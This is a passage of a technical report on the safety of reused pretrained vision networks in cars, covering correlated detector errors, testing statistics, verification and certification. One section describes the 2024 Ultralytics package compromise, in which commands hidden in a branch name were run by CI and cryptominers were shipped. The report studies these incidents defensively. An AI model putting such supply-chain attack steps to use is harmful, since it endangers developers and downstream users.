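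Tracking gives a detector several chances to recognise each pedestrian, but successive images show the same person in the same clothes and light, so its errors may repeat. If a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in any one image, and its errors are independent from image to image, the probability that it misses someone five times in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if one pedestrian in 50 wears something that the detector never recognises, it misses at least 2% of people in all five images, more than 60 times as many. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the mannequin with reflective strips, although they had the whole approach to detect it.

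Maps are the most independent of these sources, because they come from earlier drives or surveys and don't depend on today's weather. They can confirm a lane, a stop sign or a runway, but they can't show pedestrians, and they are wrong wherever roadworks have changed the layout since the last update.

A perception system can fail to use good sensor data. In 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification, from vehicle to other object to bicycle. Each time, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

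## What happens when many products use the same component

When competing makers build on the same component, their products may all fail in the same scene, or one defect may need repair in all of them at once. A second network, a radar or a map can protect a car from its own detector's errors, but none of them addresses these shared problems. A carmaker can measure how often its own two networks fail together, but it usually can't run that test on a competitor's car.

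### Monoculture and homogenization

Most research on this problem concerns hiring and lending. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field has the same crop.

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that both firms share. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With separate recruiters, the second firm can often hire its own first choice, who may be the better person even though recruiters make more mistakes than the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can have good reason to adopt the algorithm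 and yet hire worse people overall than if neither had.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the idea to systems that share only some parts, such as training data or a pretrained model. The harm they worry about is outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. For k systems with failure rates p₁ to pₖ, they measure it as

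$$H=\frac{P(\text{all }k\text{ systems fail the same person})}{p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_k}$$

H is the share of people failed by both systems, divided by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. Independent errors would therefore give a value of 1. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent errors would lead both to fail the same 1% of people. If both actually fail the same 4%, H is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4.

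### Does sharing parts make failures more alike?

Bommasani and colleagues expected more sharing to mean more homogenization. They first tested shared data, using credit and census records. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting employment or health insurance coverage, on either the same people's records or separate random samples from the same source. Using the same records generally raised homogenization, although the error rates were almost identical. In some runs, it made no difference or lowered homogenization.

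Their test of shared models is closer to camera perception. Using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained one network to recognise earrings and another to recognise necklaces. They did this in three ways: with a frozen CLIP backbone shared by both networks, with CLIP fine-tuned for each task, and with the same architecture trained from scratch. Training from scratch produced the most homogenization, though they had expected it to produce the least and the frozen backbones the most. The frozen backbones came second, and fine-tuning produced the least.

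The team suspects that the networks trained from scratch learned the peculiarities of CelebA, their only training data, and that CLIP's much broader pretraining made the other networks less likely to do so. If that is right, two firms that avoid public weights but train on the same small public dataset may have more similar failures than two firms that fine-tune the same backbone. Freezing led to more homogenization than fine-tuning, which did fit the hypothesis. But the experiment covered only two tasks on faces, and nobody has repeated it with pedestrian detectors from several makers.

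A similar test on text suggests that the number of weights models share is a poor predictor of whether they fail together. Models that kept 99.92% of the original weights had about as much homogenization as models in which fine-tuning had changed every weight.

Commercial systems also fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared facial emotion recognition services from Google, Microsoft and Face++. On one set of photographs, the three had error rates of 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3%. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 1.6% of the photographs, but they were all wrong on 6.6%.

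Improvements to individual services did little to reduce the errors they shared. Across image, speech and text services, 27% of the errors that an improving service could have corrected were ones both its competitors also made, but these accounted for only 10% of the errors it did correct. Toups and colleagues didn't know which components the companies shared, so the overlap may have other causes, including photographs that are hard for any network.

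Having many suppliers doesn't guarantee variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen independently at random. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since an unsuitable applicant should be rejected everywhere.

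### From job applicants to pedestrians

Some of these findings depend on competition for a limited number of places. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the second firm does badly because the first has already hired someone. Cars detecting pedestrians don't compete in this way, so the result doesn't apply to them.

The main argument in defence of monoculture doesn't apply to safety-critical perception. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The number of missed pedestrians isn't fixed in this way, so it can rise or fall with the quality of the shared detector.

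In a single encounter, a pedestrian's risk depends only on the car in front of her. A better detector in the next car can't help her if the first car has already hit her, whereas an applicant rejected by one firm can try another.

The worry about homogenization does apply to people who encounter many cars. Consider a woman who uses an unusual wheelchair and crosses a busy road every day. If one make of car tends not to detect her, she is in danger only from that make, but if every make has the same gap in its training, she is in danger each time she crosses. She can't choose which cars she encounters. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a similar result for job markets from Peng and Garg (2024), who found that monoculture makes outcomes more variable, particularly for people already at high risk.

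### Ten fleets and a million objects

Suppose ten companies each run a fleet of cars, and each fleet's detector misses one object in 10,000. A car from every fleet passes each of a million objects once. That makes ten million encounters and an expected 1,000 misses, whether or not the fleets share their errors. What changes is how the misses are distributed:

| Expected result | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
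|---|---|---|
| Total misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Objects that at least one fleet misses | about 1,000 | 100 |
| Objects that two or more fleets miss | about 0.5 | 100 |
| Objects that all ten fleets miss | practically 0 | 100 |
| Typical variation in the total (one standard deviation) | 32 | 100 |

Real fleets would fall somewhere in between. If n fleets each miss an object with probability p, and the correlation between any two fleets' errors is r, the variance of the number of fleets that miss it is

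$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\,r]$$

With ten fleets and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large as with independent errors, while the average stays the same.

For many accidents, the clustering makes no difference. If each pedestrian is on a quiet road and meets one car at a time, and her appearance is unrelated to the error, the expected number of injuries depends only on the total number of misses.

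Clustered errors matter when several cars meet the same hazard, such as a dark mattress lying on a motorway at night. If the cars' errors are independent and the first car misses the mattress, the next one almost certainly brakes, which gives the drivers behind a chance to slow down. But when the cars share the same errors, every automated car that follows may hit the mattress or swerve at the last moment.

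When fleets share a vision network, a change on the roads can affect all of them at once. If ten fleets use the same network and road workers switch to a new style of reflective jacket that it doesn't recognise, all ten become dangerous to those workers in the same week. A regulator could suspend one fleet and leave the others running, but suspending all ten might leave a city without robotaxis or delivery vehicles until someone has retrained and tested the network.

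Shared errors should be easier to diagnose, because a pattern is easier to see in ten reports about one mattress than in ten reports about ten objects. But each company sees about 100 misses in its own million encounters whether or not other companies' products make the same errors, so someone has to compare records from different companies to notice that the errors are shared.

### The Ultralytics compromise

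Shared software can spread a defect even faster than shared weights. In December 2024, an attacker inserted malicious code into the Python package that Ultralytics publishes for training and running its YOLO detectors. The package had already been downloaded some 61 million times, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024).

The attacker proposed a change to the project and hid commands in the name of the proposal's branch. An automated program on GitHub read the name and ran the commands, which let the attacker plant altered files in a cache that Ultralytics' release process later used. The malicious code therefore entered the package after any human review. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) recounts that Ultralytics had fixed the underlying flaw in August 2024 but reintroduced it ten days later.

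Four versions contained malicious code. The times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), and the descriptions of the code come from Schulz and colleagues.

| Version | Available (UTC) | What the added code did |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December 20:51 to 5 December 09:15 | used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December 12:47 to 13:47 | the same |
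| 8.3.45 | 7 December 01:41 to 10:08 | sent out system settings, which can include passwords, and a list of files |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December 02:27 to 10:09 | mined cryptocurrency on Linux computers |

At least one bad version was available for about 22 hours in total. ReversingLabs notes that Ultralytics had meant version 8.3.42 to fix the problem. The attacker skipped the release process for the last two versions and uploaded them directly, probably with a stolen access key.

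The attack spread quickly because many computers install the newest version automatically. Within 94 seconds of the release of version 8.3.45, Linux machines had sent the attacker 100 messages. Schulz and colleagues estimate that the messages came from about 50 machines, most of them running automated builds on GitHub.

The public source code stayed clean, according to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024). Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had altered any model weights. A harmless command in Ultralytics weight files caused some scanners to flag them falsely as malicious. The attack didn't exploit any flaw in PyPI, the public index from which developers install the package. A product that already contained an older version would have been safe unless it updated itself. The published analyses don't mention any vehicle or medical device among the victims.

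The mining software was also easy to notice because it used so much processing power. Google Colab blocked a user's account for mining within three hours of the first bad release. An attacker who had instead changed the NMS threshold slightly, or added a hidden trigger to newly trained weights, would not have been detected this way.

### Later flaws in vision software

More recent attacks have hit other machine learning packages. Nesbitt lists ten related compromises between November 2024 and May 2026, six of which put a malicious package on PyPI. In April 2026, attackers modified PyTorch Lightning, a general tool for training networks, adding code that appeared to steal passwords and access keys. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) advised users of versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 to assume that their systems might be compromised. Some of those users may train vision models, but the tool isn't specific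 to vision.

A flaw in timm, a popular library of backbones, could let a malicious weight file run an attacker's code on the computer that loaded it, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code* (2026). A researcher reported the flaw in February 2026, and the advisory appeared in July. Version 1.0.26 fixes it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15679* rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10 but notes that it isn't on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

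Ultralytics had another serious flaw, this one accidental. Aikido (2025) reports that versions 8.0.141 to 8.3.225 could run commands hidden in a user's settings, and that version 8.3.226 fixed this. In December 2025, Sonatype (2025) listed a code-injection flaw in Ultralytics software that also affected the packages UltraDetect and actnova-yolo. A developer using one of those packages might not realise that an Ultralytics warning applied to it.

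### The benefits of common use

Popular components also have more people checking them. Users outside Ultralytics noticed the first bad version overnight, and one reported that the package on PyPI differed from the public code. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) adds that public release records helped investigators. The records showed that the first two bad versions had come through the project's normal release process. The last two had no such record, which pointed to a stolen key. A company with a private detector would have had to discover all this itself.

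One corrected release can protect every developer who installs it, but bad repairs spread in the same way, as version 8.3.42 showed. Volvo had a similar problem with a software update meant to fix its cars' rear-view cameras. According to NHTSA, the update introduced a defect that could make the brakes fail after a long downhill stretch in certain driving modes.

Repairs to weights don't spread so easily. If Meta published an improved DINOv3 backbone, a detector already fine-tuned from the old one would not change. Its developer would have to fine-tune the new backbone, set the confidence threshold again and repeat the tests. If ten makers used the backbone, each would have to do this separately, and some may no longer support their products.

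Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because outcomes depend directly on that algorithm. The same should hold for a common backbone, at least when developers freeze its weights. Researchers have tested ResNet-50 for bias, bit errors and hidden triggers, and anyone can repeat those tests, whereas few outsiders can examine a private network.

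A widely studied network may also be more accurate. Suppose that in the ten-fleet example a shared detector misses one object in 20,000, half as many as the private ones. The total falls from 1,000 misses to 500, but all ten fleets miss the same 50 objects. Sharing is then safer unless ten fleets missing the same object does more than 20 times as much harm as a single miss. It probably doesn't when pedestrians meet one car at a time, but it might in a motorway pile-up.

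### Accidents and recalls

No public accident report or recall notice appears to attribute a failure to a pretrained vision network shared by several makers. Several recalls involve camera or perception software, but none of the published descriptions names a network.

In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because an error in the front camera's software could make them brake unexpectedly (Claims Journal, *Hyundai Recalling 421,000 US Vehicles Over Software Brake Issue*, 2026). The company had received 376 reports, including four crashes and four injuries, according to Consumer Reports. The same defect affected the Santa Cruz pickup and three versions of the Tucson, so a component shared within one company spread a failure across models. The cause could be a detector, a tracker or an ordinary programming mistake.

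Rivian's 2025 recall of 24,214 vehicles may have involved a perception error. CarPro reports that the hands-free driving software might fail to identify the vehicle ahead. At Ford, a module that processes images and radar data could reset when it had to track many moving objects, which made failures more common in busy cities, according to WardsAuto. Cars with this module could therefore lose automatic braking at the same time on a crowded street, even without any error in a network's weights.

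Recall reports can identify a shared supplier. A 2025 report on Lexus cars published by NHTSA limits the recall to vehicles whose parking-camera controller ran one supplier's software. The defect could freeze the rear-view image and did not involve object detection. Regulators have also traced defective physical parts across the industry. Takata's airbag inflators led to recalls by more than a dozen carmakers, and each inflator had a known manufacturer and part number.

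US carmakers report recalls separately, describing the vehicle's behaviour and the repair. These reports usually have no equivalent of a part number for a pretrained network. If two carmakers fine-tuned the same backbone and both products missed the same kind of pedestrian, one might report late braking and the other a failure to classify an object. Both could fix the problem with a software update without publishing where the weights came from.

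An investigator would need the training records and weights from both companies to establish a shared cause, because comparing the weights would identify a shared backbone that was kept frozen but not one that was distilled into another network. The investigator would then have to retrain the networks from different starting weights to see whether the error disappears.

The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that such failures don't happen. They may well be rare, though, since the largest carmakers have enough images to train their own weights.

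## What tests of a reused network can show

A popular detector may already run in thousands of products without anyone having reported a serious failure. A developer can use that record to justify less testing only if the new product uses the same weights for the same task under comparable conditions, and if people would have noticed and reported earlier failures. Engineers also rely on such records for valves and relays, often rightly, because a relay does much the same job in any cabinet. Some certification rules give credit for earlier use, but they set their own conditions for it.

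### The argument from earlier use

A record of good service applies to one combination of weights, settings and software. When people say that thousands of products use YOLOv5, they usually mean the architecture. Most of those products use fine-tuned weights, so their service records are for different networks. Even the same weight file can produce different bounding boxes after conversion to 8-bit numbers, or after a software update like the one that changed YOLO26's default head.

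Which errors do harm depends on the task. A shop that counts its visitors can tolerate a missed person, especially if a false detection later cancels the error. A detector could miss 5% of people there for years without a complaint, but that miss rate would be far too high for emergency braking.

New operating conditions can expose an old flaw, as the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket showed in 1996. Its guidance software was carried over unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so a number became too large for the 16 bits the software reserved for it, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds into the flight.

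The premise about reporting is the easiest to overlook. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, wrote that an older model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors. Separate hardware stopped the beam on that machine, so the error only blew fuses and nobody recognised it as dangerous.

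Detector failures in ordinary products leave even fewer records. If users notice 1% of misses and report 10% of those, 1,000 misses produce one report. Usually nobody knows how many people passed in front of the cameras either, so even a complete list of failures wouldn't give a failure rate.

### Networks with equal scores that behave differently

It is risky to trust a network just because it has the same architecture, training data and test score as a trusted one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Underspecification means that many different sets of weights fit the training and test data equally well, so chance decides which one a training run finds.

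Suppose every pedestrian in a dataset has visible legs and casts a shadow. One network learns to detect pedestrians by their legs and another by their shadows. Both score 100% on test images from the same collection, but the second network detects no pedestrians under an overcast sky.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The team also fine-tuned 30 networks from one set of pretrained weights. These differed by about 0.1 points on ordinary images but by nearly 2 points on low-contrast ones.

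Those networks are old now, but newer ones can have the same problem. Whenever test images come from the same collection as the training images, networks can get similar scores but perform differently on other images. A supplier that fine-tunes a detector again, even with the same data and settings, should therefore repeat its tests in fog, darkness and other difficult conditions. It can also train several versions and keep the one that does best on those tests.

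### Scores that take danger into account

A good benchmark score is also limited as evidence of safety because mean average precision (mAP), the usual detector score, does not depend on where an object is or how fast the car is approaching it. Within a class, every missed object lowers recall by the same amount. If a test set contains as many cars as people, missing a parked car 80 metres away lowers mAP about as much as missing a child in the vehicle's path.

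In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative score that they first presented in 2020. Their software predicts where the car and every real object will be over the car's braking time plus 10%, and flags any object that would come closer than a safe distance. If the detector has missed a flagged object, the software multiplies the score for that frame by a factor that depends on how severe the collision would likely be. The factor is 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect and 0 for one that would probably kill someone, so missing a child can reduce the whole frame's score to zero.

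A newer metric changes how some detectors compare. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, evaluated detectors that place boxes in three dimensions, using nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. The usual nuScenes score, NDS, combines mAP with errors in position, size and similar quantities. The team averages it with a second score, USC, which it calculates for each detected object:

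$$\text{USC}=\frac{\text{visible area of the object that the box covers}}{\text{visible area of the object}}\times\text{distance ratio}$$

The distance ratio is the object's true distance divided by its predicted distance, averaged over three points on the side facing the car and capped at 1. Suppose the back of a truck is 20 metres straight ahead, and two detectors each predict a box of the right size but get the distance wrong by two metres. The first detector's box, at 18 metres, covers the truck completely in the camera's view and isn't too far away, so its USC is 1. The second detector's box, at 22 metres, looks smaller, covers about 83% of the truck and has a distance ratio of 0.91, so its USC is 0.75. A car that relied on the second box might brake too late.

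The table compares two camera-based detectors that the team fine-tuned in the same way, with extra weight on the parts of each object nearest the car. All scores are percentages.

| Detector | mAP | NDS | USC | Average of NDS and USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | 53.25 | 52.40 | 77.0 | 64.68 |
| PGD | 47.34 | 48.87 | 81.7 | 65.28 |

PETR leads by almost six points on mAP but falls slightly behind on the combined score. The gap on the combined score is small, so the safest reading is that PETR's lead disappears. In an earlier simulation study by some of the same researchers, the combined score had a correlation of 0.925 with how often the simulated car crashed, compared with 0.699 for mAP. These correlations mean that mAP explained about half of the variation in crashes and the combined score about 86%.

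Liao and colleagues also changed the training of SparseDrive, a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. With the extra weight on nearby surfaces, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. The standard score, NDS, also fell, from 52.43 to 51.46, so a developer who chose by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions.

The combined score has its own bias, because USC does not penalise boxes that are too large or too close, even though such boxes could cause ghost braking. USC also applies only to objects the detector has found, so a missed pedestrian lowers only the NDS half. Whichever metric a developer uses to compare detectors, they need separate limits for missed people and ghost braking.

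### The size of a failure-free test

A different approach is to measure the failure rate directly. Suppose a detector fails with probability p in each encounter with a pedestrian, and that the encounters are independent. The probability that it passes n encounters without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p, the test has to be long enough that a detector with failure probability p would pass it at most 5% of the time:

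$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and the approximation works well when p is small.

| Claim to show | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| fewer than 1 failure in 100 | about 300 |
| fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| fewer than 1 failure in a million | about 3 million |

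A test car that met 20 pedestrians an hour would need 150,000 hours, or 17 years of driving day and night, to reach three million encounters. A single failure during the test raises the number of encounters required from 3/p to about 4.7/p. A detector must also be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 20,000 encounters has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure.

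Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, US road accidents killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

A detector that misses a person in one video frame will probably miss her in the next, so counting frames overstates the number of independent tests. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but if each encounter with a person lasts five seconds, those frames contain only 200 encounters.

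The formula for the effective number of voters in a group of similar networks also applies to frames. With 150 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9 between errors in any two of them, an encounter is worth

$$\frac{150}{1+149\times 0.9}\approx 1.1$$

independent trials. The whole recording is then worth about 220 trials and supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 74, instead of one in 10,000. Even separate encounters may not be independent if they happen on one street on one afternoon.

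The same arithmetic shows how much testing a good earlier record can save. Suppose the exact same system has passed a million independent encounters in daylight without a failure, and that someone would have noticed any failure. The new product will meet 30% of its pedestrians at night. Daylight adds almost nothing to the estimated risk, but the record contains no information about performance at night. To show an overall failure rate below one in 10,000, the rate at night must be below roughly one in 3,000, which takes about 9,000 failure-free encounters at night. A new test of 30,000 mixed encounters would have included the same 9,000 difficult night encounters, so the earlier record replaces only the 21,000 in daylight.

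### Conformal prediction

A developer can also accept that a detector makes errors and add a safety margin based on how large they are. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing such margins. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply it to complete detectors. The method suits reuse well, because it treats the network as a fixed box and doesn't depend on how anyone trained it. To set the margin around predicted boxes, a developer would proceed like this:

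1. Choose a detector and leave its weights alone.
2. Collect n labelled images from the new use that played no part in training. These are the calibration images.
3. Define a loss between 0 and 1 for each image, such as the share of real objects that don't fit completely inside their predicted boxes.
4. Choose an acceptable average loss α, such as 0.05.
5. Enlarge every predicted box by a margin λ, and find the smallest margin for which

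$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+L_2(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

6. Add this margin to every box when the system is in use.

The extra 1 counts the next, unseen image as a complete failure. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, the losses can total at most 4. If they total 9 with a margin of 5 pixels, 6 with 10 pixels and 3.8 with 15 pixels, the developer would choose 15 pixels from these three margins.

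The expected loss on a new image is guaranteed to be at most α, provided that there are enough calibration images to reach α and that the calibration images and the new image are drawn independently from the same source. The guarantee holds for any detector, but a poor detector needs larger margins.

Andéol and colleagues use the same idea to set the confidence threshold and to give each box a list of possible classes. They tested the method on COCO with two detectors, DETR (the original detection transformer) and a large YOLOv8, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for evaluation. The table shows their best results for each measure when they allowed a total error of 20%, half of it for box positions.

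| Result | DETR | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes kept per image | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| Real objects not completely covered | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| Growth in box size to cover whole objects | 1.3 times | 3.9 times |
| Growth in box size to cover most of each object's area | 1.0 times | 2.6 times |

Both detectors came close to the 10% target, and DETR's small excess was probably due to chance. But the margins for YOLOv8 were so large that a box 20 pixels wide and 52 tall would grow to about 79 by 205 pixels, which could make a pedestrian on the pavement appear to stand in the road. The number of boxes is also high for COCO images, which contain about seven labelled objects each. The guarantee covers missed objects but not false detections.

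The guarantee also covers only the average loss across images. Suppose the method meets a 5% target on 1,000 images, of which 900 are clear and 100 foggy. The loss could average 1% on the clear images and 41% on the foggy ones. Andéol and colleagues point out that no such method can guarantee the result for each image without further assumptions.

Calibration data must resemble the data seen in use, which creates the same difficulty as a change of ODD. A margin set on summer images has no guarantee in winter, just as the warning threshold in Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor did poorly in bad weather. The researchers' own test also departs slightly from this requirement, because they calibrated on COCO's validation images, which developers may already have used to choose among models.

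Most teams can't reach very small error rates with this method. The formula can't give an α below 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration images, and with that minimum the margin must be large enough to leave no loss in any of them. For a developer of a reused detector, the method is more useful for measuring the size of the errors in the new setting. A few hundred independent images from the developer's own cameras could show that a network with a good COCO score needs unusably large margins there.

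### What formal verification proves

Testing covers only the images that someone has collected. Formal verification can cover every image in a precisely defined set. A program called a verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. For images, the set usually contains everything within a small distance ε of one example x:

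$$|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every colour value } i$$

Most verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds for each layer. For example, suppose a tiny network's score is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.2), and it must stay above 0.05 for every input x from 0.3 to 0.7. The first term lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5, so simple bounds put the score between −0.2 and 0.6. The true score is always 0.2, but these bounds can't prove that it stays above 0.05 because they ignore that both terms depend on the same x.

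The verifier can split the input range into four pieces, each 0.1 wide. In every piece the score lies between 0.1 and 0.3, which proves the property. This process is called branch and bound. The amount of computation grows quickly, since halving the range of each of 1,000 inputs would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces. Good verifiers use tighter bounds and are selective about what they split.

An annual competition shows how far the field has come. In 2025 it included a YOLO task, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The network was a version of YOLOv2, a 2016 design, with a much smaller backbone and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The 2026 competition used the same task, with 72 cases and an average time limit of five minutes per case, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition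 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table compares this task with others from 2026.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers on tiny pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| ResNets on tiny pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 | far fewer than the original | 8,112 | 72 |
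| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

A 640 by 640 pixel colour image has about 1.2 million input values, 150 times as many as the YOLO task. The vision transformers have two or three layers, and even the smallest DINOv3 transformer has over 270 times as many parameters. The VGG-16 task shows that verifiers can at least attempt large networks, although some of its cases change only one pixel.

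The YOLO property is modest too. It requires that at least one of the network's 845 candidate boxes still finds the same object with enough confidence after any small change to the image. It applies to the raw output, before NMS, which could still delete the box. It also allows any number of false detections.

Training a network to be easy to verify often makes it less accurate. For one of the 2026 tasks, the organisers report results for small networks trained this way. One classified 83.5% of tiny test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the classification was correct and would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 per colour value. The verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6%.

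These changes are also much smaller than those a car meets on the road. One task in the competition covers indoor camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A verifier needs a formula for the set of images it checks, and nobody has one that describes every image of a child in fog. The aircraft task is easier because its five inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, and a proof can cover whole ranges of them.

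Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, work around the missing definition with a perception contract, which limits how far the network's output may be from the truth, for example in the distance to the car ahead. Engineers can then prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the output stays within these limits, but they must again test whether it does. They used a related method to correct a simulated cruise control system with a YOLO detector. The method made 33 of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation safe. In the other 12, the error limits learned from data did not hold completely.

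A proof applies only to the weights that the verifier examined, so it does not cover a fine-tuned network. Even with identical weights, an input can violate a property on one computer but not on another because the machines round numbers differently, as Kaulen and colleagues found in the 2025 competition. The 2026 rules therefore require every such input to be checked with fixed software versions. A manufacturer that converts a network to 8-bit numbers would need a new proof for that version.

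### SMIRK's safety case

The safety case for SMIRK, the open braking system built around YOLOv5s, combines several kinds of evidence. It follows AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine learning components. AMLAS starts with the component's role in the system and its safety requirements, then moves on to data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers write down a claim and the evidence for it.

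Borg and colleagues began with a requirement for the whole car: it should brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From this they derived measurable targets for the pedestrian recognition component:

- It should identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- Within 50 metres, it should miss no more than 7% of them.
- Within 80 metres, it should make at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
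- In 99% of sequences of five images, recorded at ten per second, it should miss a pedestrian in at most one image.
- It should locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- It should process at least ten images per second.

The target for sequences is a sensible addition because a braking system needs several detections in a row, but it still allows failure in one sequence in 100. If all the failed sequences showed people in the same kind of clothing, the system could meet the target while missing that group every time. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues then checked in simulation that it was good enough for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

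The images in the data must also match the type and position of the car's camera and include the full range of conditions in the ODD. The team also divided its test results by the pedestrian's distance, size and direction of movement, which is how it found the low recall for people at the edge of the frame.

SMIRK met its targets, but the tests support only a limited claim. It braked without delay in all 25 simulated encounters. By the formula for failure-free tests, this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 11%, and even that assumes the encounters were drawn at random from the ODD. The much larger number of test images doesn't make up for the small number of encounters, because many of the images are frames from the same simulated crossings.

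Suppose another company now wants to reuse SMIRK's detector. Judging by how the safety case is built, the evidence would carry over roughly as follows:

| What the company changes | What it could keep | What it would have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Only the braking software | requirements, data checks and tests of the network | tests of the complete system |
| The camera or its position | hazard analysis and test methods | data collection and all tests |
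| The weights, by fine-tuning | requirements and suitable test images | all tests, and the check for unfamiliar images |
| The task, for example to a warehouse robot | the description of the architecture | nearly everything else |

When test images are public, as SMIRK's are, a company can fine-tune its network on them or use them to choose the best-scoring of 20 versions. The images are then no longer independent evidence, and the company needs new ones that its developers haven't seen, preferably collected by someone else.

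## How certification rules treat reused networks

Authorities approve an aircraft, a car or a medical device, or one function of it, for a stated use. They do not separately approve the backbone it is built on. If an aviation authority approved a camera system that helps pilots find the runway in daylight, another company using the same backbone would still have to justify approval of its own system.

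A company that reuses a vision network might not have to produce all of its safety evidence from scratch. Safety standards have long had rules on how much of the existing evidence for a reused part still counts. But the committees that wrote these rules had ordinary software and hardware in mind, and the rules fit learned weights badly.

### Older rules for reused parts

Most makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that European and US authorities both accept. It calls reused code "previously developed software". A company that moves such code to another aircraft, gives it a new task or rebuilds it with new tools has to work out what the change affects and repeat the affected checks. If the new use requires a stricter development assurance level (DAL), the company compares its old records with what that level demands and fills the gaps. It can sometimes do this by reverse engineering,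 for example by reading the code and writing down the requirements it fulfils. Service history can also count as evidence if the code has stayed the same and the earlier conditions were similar.

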